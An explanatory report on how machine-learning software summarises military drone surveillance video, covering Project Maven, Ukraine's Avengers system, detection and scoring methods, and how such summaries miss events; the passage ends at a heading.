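# Machine-learning summaries of drone surveillance video: how they work, how they fail and who oversees them

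## What is a machine summary of drone video, and why do armed forces want one?

A machine summary of drone video is any selection or description that software makes from the footage and a person uses instead of watching all of it. It may be a box around a truck on live video, a list of clips that match a search, a short reel cut from a long flight, or a paragraph of text. Armed forces want such summaries because their aircraft record far more video than their staff can watch. Most public accounts of this work come from the United States, especially its air force.

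### The footage and the people who handle it

The usual raw material is full-motion video, which is continuous daylight or infrared video from an aircraft's camera. *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), by Lance Menthe and four colleagues at the US research institute RAND, reserves the term for video of at least 24 frames a second, about the slowest rate at which movement looks fluid to the human eye. Esri, a mapping company, specifies in its dictionary entry *full-motion video* that every frame also carries data on where the aircraft was and where the camera pointed, so that software can place the scene on a map. The view is sharp but narrow. RAND put the area in sight at tens or hundreds of square metres, such as a courtyard and a stretch of the road outside, so the camera does not record what happens one street away.

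Wide-area imagery uses a cluster of cameras to photograph a whole town at once, but only a few times a second or less. Gorgon Stare, the first such sensor that the US Air Force deployed on its Reaper drone, covered several square kilometres at two frames a second. Police have also tried wide-area imagery from crewed planes. A court opinion on FindLaw describes a 2020 programme in Baltimore that was to capture about 32 square miles (83 square kilometres) in each image, at one image a second.

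Wide-area imagery shows each object in little detail. *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (2020) uses a research dataset that covers about 35 square kilometres at 1.25 frames a second, in which a vehicle fills less than a square of 10 by 10 pixels. A car doing 50 kilometres an hour moves some 11 metres between frames, more than twice its own length, so a viewer has to work out which blurred shape in one frame matches which in the next. Cameras have since improved, and *Understanding Dynamic Scenes at Gigapixel Scale* (2026) presents drone images of 122 megapixels, in which even the smallest class of target starts at roughly 1,200 pixels. But if an analyst shrinks the whole frame to fit an ordinary high-definition monitor, a target of that size is about four pixels across. RAND noted the same difficulty with the early military sensors, whose images were too large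 for one screen and for the data links of the time. The Air Force planned to send its analysts cropped sections instead, so they were going to see only part of the imagery even before software began choosing what to show them.

Several people handle drone video before a commander acts on it. The sensor operator sits with the pilot in a ground station, often on another continent from the aircraft, and points the camera according to the needs of a "customer", usually the commander of a unit on the ground. Analysts also watch the video and report what it shows. In the US Air Force they work at a network of ground sites which, according to Air Combat Command's *Air Force Distributed Common Ground System* (2025), supports operations from Africa to Korea. When RAND studied these sites, the crew for one feed included at least one analyst who kept "eyes on" the screen continuously, another who dealt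 with the aircrew and the ground unit (called a "screener" in some US accounts), and a supervisor. Much of this communication took place in text chat rooms, so a commander might well act on an analyst's typed words without studying the video. Analysts were therefore already writing summaries of drone video before software began to do so.

The commander decides what to do with the report. Forces News describes a similar division of labour in Britain's Royal Air Force, where the Reaper analyst passes on information and others decide whether to strike, although the analyst plays a key part in that decision. Much surveillance is less directly connected to strikes. A crew may spend days recording who enters and leaves a building. The crew doesn't select targets or fire weapons, but its reports reach people who do. Targeting-adjacent surveillance here means work of this kind.

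### More video than people

According to RAND's report, the Air Force needed up to 30 analysts for the video alone to keep one Predator or Reaper camera over an area day and night. That number allows for shifts, leave and illness. The crew on duty at any one moment was more often three or four people than the official standard of seven.

Wide-area sensors threatened to multiply the workload because each could supply ten or more separate views, and a planned successor could supply 65. At 30 analysts per view, RAND calculated that the 3,900 views the Air Force might have by 2015 would require 117,000 people, a third of the active-duty force. The researchers called this a fictitious "scare number", because nobody would staff every cut-out view as if it were a separate drone. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Let the Machine do It*, Larry James, then the Air Force's intelligence chief,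 told a conference that a RAND study had put the need above 100,000 analysts by 2016, and concluded that "we have to let the machine do all that". He may have been referring to the same calculation or a related one.

The Air Force has since replaced the staffing model behind these figures. Carriere's *AF DCGS AET shift provides tailored analysis to Air Components* describes the change, which was completed in 2025. Analysts used to belong to a crew for one type of aircraft, and now work in mixed teams that take on a problem and use any relevant source, including satellites. Thirty analysts a patrol is no longer a rule for assigning people, but it remains a fair indication of how much work one camera creates.

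For urgent work, RAND advised against saving staff by giving each analyst more screens. It based this advice on British experiments from the early 1970s, which concerned prison guards rather than drone crews but involved a comparable task. People watched staged footage of a prison and pressed a button when they saw something suspicious, such as a prisoner paying undue attention to an outer wall. With one screen they caught every incident. With four or nine they caught 83 to 84 per cent, and with sixteen no more than 64 per cent. In one part of the work, detection also fell over time, from 71 per cent in the first hour to 62 per cent in the second.

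Allen (2017), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that a team working around the clock could analyze only a fraction of one drone's data, and that nobody ever looked at most of what the sensors collected. RAND, by contrast, reported that each feed had an analyst watching it. The accounts probably differ because RAND described live video from the Air Force's Predators and Reapers, while Allen included smaller drones and everything their sensors produced. An analyst can also watch a feed without extracting all the information in it.

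Ukraine has the same problem as the United States. Oleksandr Dmitriev founded a Ukrainian non-profit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 front-line drone crews. He told Reuters that the system had collected two million hours of video since 2022 (RNZ, 2024). One person watching eight hours a day, with no days off, would need almost 700 years to watch it all.

*Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) reports that US analysts still scan imagery and pick out objects largely by hand, nearly nine years after the Pentagon launched Project Maven to automate part of that job. The paper covers satellite pictures as well as drone video, and it argues for faster adoption, which may bias its account. But it is recent, and Pierson once directed analysis at the US agency for satellite and aerial imagery.

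### Four kinds of summary

*Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)* (Cordova, Millard and colleagues, 2013) recommended using software to draw analysts' attention to the significant frames. Colonel Kristofer Gifford, an Air Force intelligence officer, compared the need to watching football in remarks reported by C4ISRNET. Few American football fans watch every Sunday game from beginning to end, he said; they watch highlights, or a channel called RedZone that cuts to each score as it happens. He said analysts needed the same thing for full-motion video. The comparison is apt, except that surveillance has no agreed equivalent of a touchdown, because what matters in an hour of video depends on who is asking and why.

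In an invented example, a drone circles a farm compound beside a road from 2:00 to 3:00. At 2:07 a white pickup stops at the gate, and two men carry some long, thin objects inside. At 2:20 two children come into the yard, play for six minutes and go back in. A motorcycle passes at 2:31 without slowing. At 2:48 the pickup leaves. The rest of the video shows only a wall, a parked tractor and some goats.

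An *alert* is a notice, often a box drawn on the live picture, that software has found something of a specified kind. If the analyst has asked for vehicles, boxes appear around the pickup at 2:07 and the motorcycle at 2:31, and another may stay on the tractor for the whole hour. The children get no box because nobody asked for people, but an analyst who looks away from the boxes can still see them on the screen.

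*Search results* come afterwards. The analyst types "pickup at the gate" and gets a list of clips ranked by how well they match: the arrival, the departure and third, by mistake, the tractor beside the wall. This saves most of an hour, but it covers only what the analyst thought to ask about, so someone who searches for pickups will not learn that there are children in the house.

To make a *highlight reel*, software scores every segment of the recording and joins the highest-scoring ones into a short video. A three-minute reel might show the arrival, the unloading, the motorcycle and the departure. Two small figures in a yard could easily score too low to be included. The reel would then cut straight from the unloading to the motorcycle, and a viewer would have no reason to wonder about the time in between.

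A *written summary* is text that software generates from the video: "A white pickup arrived at 2:07. Two men carried long objects into the compound. The vehicle left at 2:48." Every statement here is true, but an officer who reads it cannot tell whether the objects looked more like irrigation pipes or weapons, which the clip might have settled. Researchers have begun to build training data for military text of this kind. *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025), a survey, lists a training set of 7,192 still images from low-flying drones and ground robots, with five captions for each image. The set is research material, and its still images are much simpler than an hour of video.

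An analyst who had watched the hour attentively would have known about the children.

### Live watching and the archive

How much an omission matters depends partly on when it happens. In live monitoring, analysts see events a few seconds after they occur, and troops under fire may be waiting for a warning from them. An alert that arrives a minute late may be useless, and an analyst who receives it on time has little chance to check it against anything else.

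Software can process archived video more slowly than a live feed, and analysts can go back to footage it passed over, since that footage is still in storage. In Allen's example, analysts rewind the video after a roadside bomb explodes to see who planted it, where they came from and where they went. Gifford suggested that for work without a deadline, a computer might tell the analyst every three days what had happened in an area of possible interest.

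In practice, armed forces have given recorded video lower priority than live video. Wilson and Patel (2015), in *Cognitive Load Assessment for Intelligence Analysts through FMV (FMV) Analytics*, describe how US analysts worked before the Army system that the two were helping to test. Analysts could look up recordings by place or time, but had to watch all of the video to find anything in it. Live missions took up the available staff, and most recordings went unexamined. It is hard to say how much intelligence the analysts missed as a result. A briefing slide from the analogue video era, *Motion Imagery Has Significant Post-Real-Time Value*, in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists, cites British studies in which live viewing extracted only 30 per cent of the available intelligence. The slide does not explain how the remaining 70 per cent was measured, so the figure is better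 evidence that reviewing recordings is useful than of how much intelligence it adds.

### Misses and false alarms

Software that selects footage can make two kinds of error. It can fail to pass on something relevant (a *miss*), or it can pass something on under the wrong description (a *false alarm*).

Suppose vehicles stop at the farm gate ten times in a week of recordings, and an analyst asks the software for every stop. It returns 16 clips. Eight show a vehicle stopping, and the other eight are false alarms that show the tractor, a shadow or passing traffic. The software missed two stops. *Recall* is the share of relevant items that the software found, here eight out of ten, or 80 per cent. *Precision* is the share of returned items that were relevant, here eight out of 16, or 50 per cent. The people who watched four prison screens had a recall of a little over 80 per cent.

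Raising one of these measures usually lowers the other. With a looser setting, the software might return 40 clips that include all ten stops. Recall would rise to 100 per cent, but precision would fall to 25 per cent, and the analyst would have two and a half times as much to watch. A stricter setting might return five clips, all correct, but miss half the stops.

False alarms are also easier to find than misses. An analyst who plays the 16 clips will notice most of the false alarms, because they are on the screen. To count the two misses, somebody would have to watch the whole week of video, which is the labour the software was supposed to save. With a written summary, even the false alarms may be hard to catch unless the reader goes back to the video. It therefore matters what changes when a person judges a selection instead of the full footage, and recall and precision alone do not measure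 this.

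## Where is such software in use, and what does it do there?

The United States and Ukraine both use software to pick things out of drone video in real operations. Officials in both countries nearly always describe software that produces alerts. Accounts of software that searches video are rarer, and accounts of software that makes highlight reels or writes text directly from the video are rarer still. Almost every published figure comes from a government that runs the software or a company that sells it.

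### Project Maven's beginnings

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017. The team started with video from the ScanEagle, a small catapult-launched drone, and by December people had labelled 150,000 images by hand to train the first models. Pierson describes the core function as object detection, or finding and labelling things such as vehicles in the picture, which makes it a form of alert.

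Cameron Stanley, who once led the project and now runs the Pentagon's AI office, explained its purpose in a public demonstration in March 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), he said that people who stare at aircraft video all day get tired and distracted, and "they miss things". The project's solution was to use software to show them where to look.

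Pierson credits Maven's early success to its narrow aim. The team focused on one task, detection, and fitted it into analysts' existing work, while engineers kept revising the models using data from live missions. Pierson blames institutions more than technology for how much analysts still search by hand. Analysts are personally accountable for their judgments, so they prefer to check for themselves, and secrecy rules often keep developers from getting the imagery they need to retrain a model. Some uses also require the models to identify objects more specifically. An analyst counting vehicles may only need to know that something is a tank, while someone choosing targets may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90.

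### Two systems called Maven

Around 2022 the Pentagon began to divide the project among several offices, and people have since used the name Maven for two things. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) distinguishes them most clearly. NGA Maven is a set of image-analysis tools run by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency for satellite and aerial imagery. The Maven Smart System, or MSS, is an interface that combines many kinds of data on one screen. Its developer is Palantir, a US data-analysis company that became a leading contractor after Google withdrew in 2018.

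NGA took over its part in January 2023. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the agency's website, lists two separate lines of work, one on wide-area searches of overhead images and the other on full-motion video. The models detect and identify objects, and NGA passes the results to other platforms. The agency works mainly with satellites, so its totals are a poor measure of how much drone video the models process.

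Suppose a drone films a truck. An NGA model finds the truck in the video and labels it. The label and the truck's position then go to another program, which may be MSS. There, an officer sees a mark on a map, along with satellite pictures, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly units. The officer can open the underlying material or work from the mark alone. In Stanley's demonstration, a few clicks turned a detection into an item in a workflow, and the system then proposed ways to strike the detected object and weapons to use.

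MSS does much more than process video. In budget documents quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026), officials wrote that it combines thousands of data streams and asked for more than $1.5 billion to extend access to it. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes drone video as one feed among several and reports that the system processes about six million pages of text a day. *Pentagon Finding More Uses for Maven* (ExecutiveGov, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has also found uses for it in logistics, force readiness and budgeting.

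*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official as saying that users of MSS rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, a period that included the war with Iran. Some of those users plan supplies and may never see anything taken from a drone. NGA's figure of 20,000 active users in May 2025 counts people who received NGA Maven's output through more than 35 different military programs. Because the NGA and MSS figures count different groups, they can't be compared to measure growth, and neither shows how many people rely on summaries of drone video.

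The Pentagon adopted detection software because people could not watch all the video, and there are now too many detections for people to read. Whitworth (2025), then NGA's director, said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that the agency received millions of detections a day and was using AI to sift them.

Whitworth also described two tools that handle drone footage more directly. MAPSTER stores still images and full-motion video from drones in one place. GAMBLER lets soldiers train a new detection model in hours or days instead of months, and sends the results over tactical radios to handheld devices, including those carried by members of a platoon. US troops have tried both tools in exercises, including one in Germany with the 10th Mountain Division. An exercise shows that the tools can run on a unit's own equipment, but it doesn't test how well they find an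 enemy who is hiding.

### What moved in 2026

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a change in who runs Maven. According to a Reuters report carried in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), oversight was to move from NGA to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office within 30 days, and the Army was to handle future contracts with Palantir. By this account, NGA seems to have lost Maven altogether.

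The memo itself was narrower. Its passage on the transfer, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), concerns the administration, oversight and support of MSS. Feinberg also made MSS a "program of record" by the end of September, which means a programme with its own line in the defence budget. NGA's Maven had held that status since 2023. Katrina Manson, a journalist whose book on the project draws on more than 200 interviews, told DefenseScoop that, as the memo was worded, nothing should in theory change for NGA's Maven, though she intended to check.

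Later testimony supports Manson's reading. On 16 April, a week after the 30 days ended, NGA's director told Congress that the agency's analysts use computer vision of the kind found in Maven to detect objects and decide what to examine first (Bredenkamp, 2026, *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement*). Most likely, then, the Palantir interface moved and the image-analysis models stayed where they were.

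The receiving office changed its name to the Super Intelligence Office in November, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) places MSS under that office, which confirms the move. But Pentagon spokespeople would not tell Vincent who directs the MSS programme, and an anonymous source said that the colonel named to the post in August no longer held it.

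### Ukraine's systems

Ukraine's main system is DELTA, the defence ministry's battle-management network, which shows friendly and enemy positions on a live map. Drone crews stream video into a part of DELTA called Vezha, where a detector called Avengers marks enemy vehicles and equipment. This can take as little as two seconds, according to Digital State, a Ukrainian government site.

The ministry reported in September 2024 that the detector was finding 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week in video from drones and fixed cameras (*12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*). In 2025, a deputy minister reported over 50,000 video streams a month, including those from fixed-wing drones (the ministry's *Over 50,000 video streams monthly*). By August 2026 the figure was more than 100,000 drone streams a month. These figures measure activity, and they show that use is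 wide and growing. The 12,000 weekly detections may represent fewer than 12,000 vehicles, because one tank can appear in several crews' video on the same day.

In its August announcement, *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the ministry also said that the software detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time, after training on five million labelled frames from the battlefield. This is a figure for recall. The announcement gives no figure for precision, so a reader cannot tell how many of the software's detections were wrong. Digital State applies the same 70 per cent to vehicles and equipment only, which is an easier standard if "all enemy targets" includes infantry. In an earlier announcement, *The battlefield video analysis platform known as Vezha is now accessible*, the ministry said that its developers were still working on detecting enemies under camouflage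 or in dense woods.

In *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, Bondar (2024) judged that the country's military AI was being deployed experimentally and mostly did supporting work. Two months earlier, the ministry had announced 12,000 detections a week. Both can be true, because software can process a great deal of video before most units depend on it.

Later in August 2026 the ministry said that AI saves analysts up to 90 per cent of the time they spend looking for signs of the enemy in photos and video, and that a person still decides whether to strike, as UNN reported in *The Ministry of Defense stated that AI saves up to 90%*. The claim covers only this stage of the work, and "up to" makes it a best case. More importantly, the figure doesn't measure accuracy. Cutting a search from ten hours to one saves nine hours whether the software finds every position or half of them.

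The Ukrainian program Clarity, which marks suspicious objects on reconnaissance photographs, is also promoted as a way to save time. A company representative, quoted in Mezha's *Ukraine has developed artificial intelligence to detect disguised Russian positions* (2025), said that analysts take up to six hours to go through the 1,500 to 2,000 photographs from a single flight, but only 20 to 30 minutes with Clarity. That is roughly one second per photograph, compared with more than ten by hand. Analysts can't study every photograph at that speed, so the saving must come from not looking closely at most of them, which is safe only if the unmarked ones contain nothing of military interest.

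Drone crews seem to use the software differently, as a backup. In October 2026 a project manager at the drone maker TAF Industries told RBC-Ukraine that experienced crews fly over the same sector for months, mainly looking for changes since the last flight, such as fresh vehicle tracks or a newly dug trench. The work is exhausting, so software helps by highlighting shapes that look like vehicles or camouflaged positions. Analysts at the command post then watch the video again to catch anything the operator missed, and compare it with other intelligence. At night the crews use thermal cameras, which show less detail but make a running engine or a group of soldiers stand out against cold ground.

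In this arrangement a person watches the whole flight, and the software's highlights are an additional check. The software can't save close to 90 per cent of the operator's time, because the operator never stops watching. A miss by the software also does less harm, because two sets of people may still catch what it missed. The ministry's claim and the manager's account can both be true, but they describe different jobs, and only the analysts in the ministry's version use a summary instead of the footage.

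The manager added that units pool video from many drones on shared servers, where algorithms search for patterns such as the movement of columns and supplies. Another large pool is OCHI, the non-profit system that Reuters reported in 2024 had two million hours of video. It lets commanders see the feeds of nearby crews together, and its archive could be used to train AI. These accounts don't describe what an analyst gets back from the pooled video, so they don't show that it is being summarized.

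### NATO, Israel and France

NATO bought its own version of MSS in March 2025 for the command that runs its operations. The purchase does not show that NATO's staff receive summaries made from drone video.

In 2023 and 2024, +972 Magazine described two Israeli military systems: Gospel, which recommends buildings to strike, and Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants. As described, both recommend targets using intelligence from several sources and are not tools for watching drone footage.

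The French firm Preligens sells software that monitors sites in satellite images and alerts analysts to aircraft, ships and vehicles. *French AI firm to process drone footage for automatic threat detection* (Gosselin-Malo, 2024) reports that the company said it was adding drone video, but that product was still in development.

### Documented and advertised uses

| System | Material | Product | Who describes it | Status |
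|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGA Maven (US) | Satellite images and drone video | Alerts | NGA and its directors | In service |
| Maven Smart System (US) | Many sources, including drone video | Alerts on a shared map | Pentagon officials | In service |
| MAPSTER and GAMBLER (US) | Drone stills and video | Alerts | Whitworth | Used in exercises |
| Avengers (Ukraine) | Video from drones and fixed cameras | Alerts | Ukraine's Ministry of Defence | In service |
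| Clarity (Ukraine) | Drone photographs | Alerts | Its maker | Advertised |
| Preligens (France) | Satellite images, with drone video planned in 2024 | Alerts | Its maker | Drone use advertised |

There is good evidence that NGA Maven and Avengers are in service, because officials have described both repeatedly over several years, and in NGA's case to Congress. The evidence on how well they work is much weaker. Janes and Euromaidan Press both repeat the 70 per cent figure for Avengers, but they attribute their information to the ministry, so the figure still comes from one source with an interest in it. The American claims are mostly about speed and staffing. Whitworth said that 20 people using both Mavens had matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. Neither that comparison nor the 90 per cent figure covers what the 20 people missed.

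Less public information is available about search, highlight reels and written summaries than about alerts. Ukraine's pooled servers may support some kind of search. NGA said in 2025 that it would start sending commanders wholly machine-generated reports, but it did not say that software would write them from drone video alone. Most of the detailed evidence on these three products comes from research prototypes.

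## How does software choose which parts of a drone video to show?

Software that makes a highlight reel usually works in six steps. It steadies the picture, detects objects, links the detections into tracks, cuts the video into segments, scores each segment, and fills the viewer's available time with the highest-scoring segments. Alerts need only the early steps. Mistakes in early steps affect later ones. If the detector misses a person, that person has no track, adds nothing to any segment's score, and appears in the reel only if the software picks that segment for another reason. Published accounts of these steps come from prototypes and a patent, not from fielded systems.

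### Finding and following objects

A drone's camera moves, so even a wall changes position from one frame to the next. *Summarizing Salient Events in Unmanned Aerial Videos*, an IBM patent (Fan, Miyazawa and colleagues, 2015), describes one way to correct for this. The software picks out corner points, such as the corners of a roof, and finds the same points in the next frame. It uses them to work out how to shift, turn and stretch one frame to line up with the other. Anything that still differs has probably moved on the ground. Noise and changing light also cause differences, so the software compares each frame with both its neighbours and keeps only what differs from both. It then discards patches that hardly move.

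This method finds moving things of any kind but misses a sentry who stands still. Object detectors rely on appearance instead. They are models trained on labelled pictures to draw a box around each thing they recognise and give it a class and a confidence score. The software then drops boxes that score below a set threshold. *Semantics First, Pixels Later* (Xu, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.3 out of 1 in its prototype for drones with poor radio links. A detector can find a parked truck if trucks are among its classes.

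That list can be very short. Microsoft's *FMV Grounding*, an experimental detector for full-motion video, has six classes: person, vehicle, bike, aircraft, ship and maritime objects. It ignores everything else "by design", which Microsoft says keeps the output focused and easy to audit. A user can restrict the detector to some of the six classes by typing a request, but can't add a seventh. In the invented farm video from the first section, such a detector could put boxes around the pickup and the two men at 2:07, but not around the long objects they carried inside. Its test results wouldn't reveal this failure, because the average recall of 83 per cent that Microsoft reports on its own test images covers only objects in the six classes.

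Tracking software links the boxes from frame to frame and gives one identity to those that seem to show the same object. If a truck passes behind a tree and gets a new identity when it reappears, the software records one long visit as two short ones. Detectors tend to give low scores to blurred or half-hidden objects, so a tracker that discards low-scoring boxes loses those objects. *Hybrid Visual Telemetry for Bandwidth-Constrained Robotic Vision* (2026) explains that the tracker ByteTrack tries to link nearly every box, including low-scoring ones. Objects in drone footage are still hard to track because they are small and crowded together, and the camera moves.

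### Segments, scores and the review budget

Software that cuts the video every ten seconds will sometimes cut a movement in half. Film-editing software often cuts where the colours change instead, but a close crop of one car has much the same colours throughout. *Unsupervised object-level video summarization with online motion auto-encoder* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2018) therefore cuts each object's track where its motion changes, so that a car's approach and its right turn become separate clips. *AirVT-15k* (2026), a collection of drone videos for research on search, uses clips of about 15 to 30 seconds that overlap where a cut would otherwise divide an event.

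The software then scores each segment. In the IBM patent, the score depends on how smooth the objects' tracks are. At each point on a track, the software measures the angle α between the lines to the previous point and the next one, calculates (1 − cos α)/2, and averages the results over the track. A straight line scores 1, a right-angled turn 0.5 and a complete reversal 0. The software discards tracks that score below a chosen threshold and adds up the remaining scores to get the segment's total. Fan and colleagues reason that a very erratic path is unlikely to belong to a person. This is a sensible way to filter out tracking errors, but people under fire also move erratically. Four cars driving steadily down a road would together score close to 4, while a man dodging from wall to wall would score less than 1.

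Newer methods usually train a neural network to score individual frames. They then usually average the frame scores within each segment, according to *Video Summarization Using Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of more than 40 such methods by Apostolidis, Adamantidou and colleagues (2021). Averaging makes brief events less likely to be selected. Suppose a man throws a bag over a wall during two seconds of a 20-second segment. If those two seconds score 10 and the other eighteen score 1, the segment averages 1.9 and ranks below an uneventful segment that scores 3 throughout.

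Finally, the software fills the review budget, which is the amount of footage a person has time to watch. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates this step in a set of slides, *Applying Video Summarization to Aerial Surveillance* (Pitstick, Hansen and colleagues, 2018). The example has eight segments, which score, in order, 8.3, 1.5, 3.6, 4.4, 6.7, 2.8, 8.7 and 4.5. If all eight are the same length and the analyst has time for 25 per cent of the video, the software can keep two. It picks the first (8.3) and the seventh (8.7) and plays them in their original order. The fifth segment is left out, although its 6.7 is well above the remaining scores. At 15 per cent, the figure on the slide and the usual one in research, only one whole segment fits.

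Real segments differ in length, so choosing among them is an example of the knapsack problem, the problem of filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable set of items. The best set may leave out the most valuable item. If the highest-scoring segment, at 8.7, lasts two minutes, the other seven last one minute each, and the analyst has two minutes, the software should choose the segments that score 8.3 and 6.7, because their combined score is 15.0.

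A fixed budget also doesn't adjust for how much happened. If the reel is limited to a quarter of the video, it will show mostly nothing after an uneventful night, but will leave out three quarters of the fighting when a firefight fills the whole video. The software could instead keep every segment above a certain score, but then nobody would know in advance how long the reel would be.

### Scoring by novelty

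In the SEI's project, which ran in 2017 and 2018, a score such as 8.3 measured how unusual a segment was. The institute wanted to know whether academic software for making highlights would work on military video. In an earlier set of slides, *Foundations for Summarizing and Learning Latent Structure in Video*, Pitstick and Morris (2017) proposed the method as a candidate for Project Maven.

The method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a much smaller code and tries to rebuild the input from it. The network gets better at rebuilding the kinds of input it is trained on often, but remains bad at rebuilding others. The SEI used the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the original and the rebuilt version, as the score. A clip that the network rebuilds badly counts as unusual, so nobody has to define "unusual" beforehand or label any examples.

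Zhang and colleagues, who developed the method, applied it to clips of single moving objects. They took three frames from each clip, at the start, middle and end, and turned each into a list of 8,192 numbers describing the object and its immediate surroundings. They first trained the network only on still objects from 40 minutes of video, so that movement would stand out later. To make these training clips, they copied each picture of an object three times. The software then summarised new video in batches of 1,000 frames, scoring all the clips in a batch and then training on them before starting the next.

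Because of this continuing training, the standard for what is unusual changes during the video. The first pickup to stop at the farm gate may score high, but by the tenth visit the network has trained on many similar clips and the score will probably have fallen. This helps an analyst who wants a reel without repetition, but not one trying to establish that the same truck comes every evening, who needs to see the later visits.

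Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 30 street-surveillance videos of about 100 seconds each, in which one person had marked the key movements, such as fast cars and pedestrians crossing the road. They measured average precision, a score for a ranked list that is higher when relevant items come before irrelevant ones, with 1 being perfect. The autoencoder scored 0.285, a clear improvement on an older technique's 0.154. Its ranking still matched the person's choices poorly, even though a clip counted as correct if it overlapped a marked one by little more than a tenth in time and position. Part of the reason may be that the person was not marking what was rare, since a movement such as a bus turning left can be important without being unusual.

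### The Baltimore trial

The SEI then tried the method on aerial video that the FBI had recorded during the 2015 protests in Baltimore. The footage served as a stand-in for military video. It switched between daylight and infrared, and the team divided it into pieces of about 30 minutes.

Vehicles were fairly easy to detect. Pitstick and colleagues reported that the software detected them with a precision of 0.89, which would mean that 89% of the boxes it labelled as vehicles were correct. But the team's slides from the previous year give 0.89 as the *average* precision, a different measure, for vehicles in infrared after the team had retrained a standard detector on about 300 labelled images. The slides are more specific and probably correct, in which case the share of correct boxes is unknown.

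The main problem was that people were too small in the picture for the best techniques of the time to detect and track, which the slides call the "small people" problem. Researchers have worked on it a great deal since, and *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 150 papers from ten years. In 2018, however, the team had to drop the part of the method that dealt with individual objects and run the autoencoder on the whole picture, so the trial did not test the method as designed. The whole picture also changes when the sensor operator zooms, pans or switches to infrared, so some of the "unusual" moments may have reflected only these camera changes.

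With a budget of 5 per cent, the software cut 30 minutes of video to 90 seconds. Pitstick and colleagues found that the reel included at least some of the most important scenes, such as bright flashes that may have been fireworks, but their slides give no figure for how many it caught or missed. The reel showed the kinds of scene in the video, though a viewer might find it difficult to follow the "plot". This is a serious weakness for surveillance, where a flash matters because of who caused it and what the crowd did next. The software could drop the moments before and after a flash unless they were unusual too. The team thought the method might be useful for sorting through a large collection of videos.

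Processing took 70 minutes and 36 seconds, more than twice as long as the video. Extracting the frames took 14 minutes, and scoring and selection took eight. Cutting the video into segments took 48, because the software compared the pieces of video with one another to decide where to cut. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of pieces, so an hour of video would need about four times as many as half an hour. Faster computers have since reduced such times, but in 2018 the method was too slow for live monitoring.

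### Scoring by relevance to a task

An autoencoder has no information about what the analyst wants to know. *AHA* (Chang, De Melo and Lukin, 2025) instead scores each frame by how well it fits a task the user types in. De Melo and Lukin work at the US Army Research Laboratory, and Chang did the research as a fellow there. AHA is built on a vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text and normally answers in text, although here its main output is a number.

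AHA scores each frame as it arrives, without access to later ones, so it could in principle support live monitoring. It processes one frame per second of video. It keeps the text of the task in memory throughout, along with the 2,048 most recent tokens, the small units into which it breaks text and images. Each frame takes up 49 tokens, so the memory covers only about 40 seconds of video. When the pickup leaves the farm at 2:48, nothing from its arrival at 2:07 remains in memory.

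For each frame, the model produces three numbers. *Relevance* is how well the frame fits the task, *informativeness* is whether it adds something new, and *uncertainty* is how far off the relevance estimate might be. AHA combines them as follows:

score = α × informativeness + β × relevance − ε × (uncertainty − τ)

The last term applies only when uncertainty is above the threshold τ. For a test on robot video, Chang and colleagues set α to 0.2, β to 1.556, ε to 1.0 and τ to 0.053.

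Suppose an analyst asks for people near the farm. One frame shows a man in plain view on the road, with an informativeness of 0.5, a relevance of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.05. The uncertainty is below the threshold, so the frame scores 0.2 × 0.5 + 1.556 × 0.6, or about 1.03. Another frame shows a blurred shape under some trees beside the house. With an informativeness of 0.5 and a relevance of 0.8, it would score 1.34, but its uncertainty is 0.553, exactly 0.5 above the threshold, so it loses 0.5 and scores 0.84. The frame of the man therefore ranks first, although the frame of the blurred shape has a higher relevance score.

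Chang and colleagues defend the penalty by arguing that a system should flag a highlight only when it is confident. That makes sense where false alarms are the main worry. In surveillance there is a good case for the reverse, because an analyst can often settle a doubtful sighting by looking, and the man in plain view needs less checking. But changing the minus sign to a plus would not work, because the worst footage would rise to the top of the list. A frame of pure static, with informativeness and relevance of only 0.1 and an uncertainty of 2.053, would score 2.18, while the shape under the trees would score 1.84. It would be better to reserve part of the review budget for frames that are both uncertain and relevant, and to rank them separately.

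The published settings for AHA differ in whether uncertainty raises or lowers a frame's rank. In the version that Chang and colleagues used without tuning it to a particular set of videos, ε is −2.9. Subtracting a negative number adds to the score, so this version moves uncertain frames *up* the ranking. So does the setting for Charades, a set of videos used to test whether software can find a described moment. The paper's text always describes the term as a penalty, so the minus signs may be misprints. If they are correct, the effect of uncertainty was decided by whichever setting gave the best test result, and anyone who adapted AHA for drone video would have to decide again whether uncertainty should raise or lower a frame's rank.

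### What AHA learned and how well it did

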